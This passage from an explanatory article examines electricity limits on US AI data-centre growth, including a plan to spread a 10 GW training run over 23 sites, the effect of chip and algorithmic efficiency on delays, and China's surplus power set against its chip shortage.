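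Smaller companies may find money harder to raise. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing. The largest companies' finances are stretched too. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

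Local opposition has blocked or delayed more than $60 billion of projects, according to rokosbas in the newsletter *The Real AI Bottleneck*. That is little more than 1 GW of capacity if the total includes chips, but nearly 6 GW if it covers only buildings. The state pauses in Texas and Oregon could affect much more. Opposition is partly a result of scarce power, because people who expect data centres to raise their bills have a reason to resist them.

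### Splitting a training run across 23 sites

There may be no single site in the US that can supply 10 GW by 2030. The country's largest power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. John Ketchum of NextEra has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would link the sites. Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their proposed changes to the model, combine them, and start the next batch.

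Communication must be fast enough not to hold up the chips. Epoch assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion:

2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion = 1.8 million batches

100 days / 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds per batch

With 16 bits for each parameter and a link that carries 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) a second, an exchange takes:

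72 trillion × 16 bits / 6,000 trillion bits per second = 0.19 seconds

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre. The total is less than 5% of the time spent on each batch, so the run would last at most five days longer. Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and about $150 billion for the chips.

Companies have already split AI training between locations on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Splitting a training run adds equipment that can fail, makes the software more complex, and requires permits in several states. Epoch expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split training between sites.

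The plan's weakness is its power supply, because most of the plants are idle only when the grid doesn't need them. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of its potential output and runs at peak times. A data centre that used it on a January morning would take capacity from the PJM grid when reserves were lowest. Epoch concedes that these plants are unlikely to be available. Spreading 10 GW of data centres over 23 sites would also add 10 GW to peak demand unless the sites accepted interruptions.

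A training run spread across 23 sites could continue when individual sites had to cut their power use. If each site cut back for 85 hours a year, the Duke study's average, and no two cuts coincided, one site would be affected for 1,955 hours (23 × 85), or 22% of the year. During those hours, the other 22 sites could carry on with a slightly smaller batch. In a storm as wide as Fern, however, many of the sites would have to cut back at once.

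Splitting a training run across sites removes the need to find one huge site, but it doesn't solve a shortage across the eastern grid. Companies can also build abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) linked early plans for sites in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates to limits on US electricity supply. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US had almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing in May 2025. It argues for building more AI computing with a coalition of partner countries.

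A foreign site can train an American company's models, but another government has authority over the building and its electricity supply. The site can also be exposed to war. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the AI buildout but could disrupt investment from the Gulf.

### From less computing to later models

Companies can partly make up for slow power growth with better chips. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a site with a fixed power connection could nearly double its computing capacity in two years, but it would have to buy a full new set of chips. Researchers also find ways to train models with less computing. The amount needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has halved about every eight months since 2012, according to research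 that S&P Global cites.

A leading company can also take a larger share of existing computing. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the companies that develop the most advanced models, so these companies' computing can grow faster than the world total for a while. After that, the growth of the total limits them.

The possible delay depends on whether better training methods themselves require more computing. Suppose power for AI grows by 50% a year instead of doubling. With chips improving by 40% a year, and training methods becoming 2.8 times as efficient each year (one halving every eight months), effective computing grows like this:

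Power doubles: 2.0 × 1.4 × 2.8 = 7.8-fold a year

Power grows by 50%: 1.5 × 1.4 × 2.8 = 5.9-fold a year

When power growth falls by half, a level of effective computing that would have taken three years to reach takes only about six months longer.

This assumes that training methods improve at the same pace regardless of chip supply. But researchers need chips to test their ideas and, according to Ostrovsky, AI companies use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. If progress in methods slowed by the same proportion as growth in computing, three years of progress would take about 14 months longer.

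| Assumption about training methods | Time for three years of progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| They improve at the same pace | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| They slow in proportion to computing | 4.2 years | 14 months |

The longer delay becomes more plausible as AI does more of the research, because AI researchers run on chips too.

### China's spare power and scarce chips

Ma toured China's AI centres in 2025 and found that people treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Goldman expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, four times the 100 GW that Epoch and EPRI considered plausible for AI worldwide that year.

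Not all of the 400 GW would be available for data centres, because China needs reserves too. If its peak demand were 2,000 GW, for example, a 15% reserve would take up 300 GW and leave 100 GW for new customers, which would still be a large surplus.

China is also adding capacity much faster than the US. *Power Divide*, a fincom newsletter, reports that China added 543 GW in 2025, for a total near 3,900 GW. Wind and solar made up 434 GW of the increase, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, and most of that couldn't be relied on for much power on a winter night. The other 109 GW is still about twice the 53 GW of all types that the US added. China has also built single transmission lines that carry more than 10 GW, while the highest-capacity corridors in the US carry 6 to 7 GW.

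The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes the US as short of power and China as short of chips and the fast memory used with them. US export controls limit China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Smugglers bring in some chips despite the controls, but nobody has a reliable count.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. China would need about 14 such sites to match Colossus 2. It could probably power them, but Huawei would have to make 14 times as many chips.

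Cheap electricity does little to close that gap. Chinese industrial power costs about 30% less than American power, according to Bank of America figures in The Daily Star. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much energy for the same work, its electricity bill would still be 40% higher (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). Plentiful power lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips that an American company with a limited grid connection would reject, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

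AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated China's share of the world's computing power at 15%. In its scenario for 2026 and 2027, China pools two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world's total, in one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20% of the total. China would remain somewhat behind even with strong central direction.

The US lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. The best openly released models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A six-month delay in American progress could therefore erase the lead over those models if Chinese developers kept their pace. But American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese developers learn partly from American work, so a US slowdown could slow them too.

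China also has some influence over American construction. It is the world's largest producer of transformers and other grid equipment, according to NYU DRI, and late transformer deliveries are already delaying American data centres. Huang has said an American data centre takes about three years to build, whereas China can build a hospital in a weekend. Epoch's satellite data show that the largest American sites take less than two years, so his comparison exaggerates the difference for the leading AI companies.

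China's spare power capacity would matter most if Chinese companies could get many more chips, either because China's own factories improved or because the US relaxed its export controls. They could then install the chips without waiting years for a grid connection. Until then, an extra gigawatt is worth more to an American company with chips on order than to a Chinese company without them.
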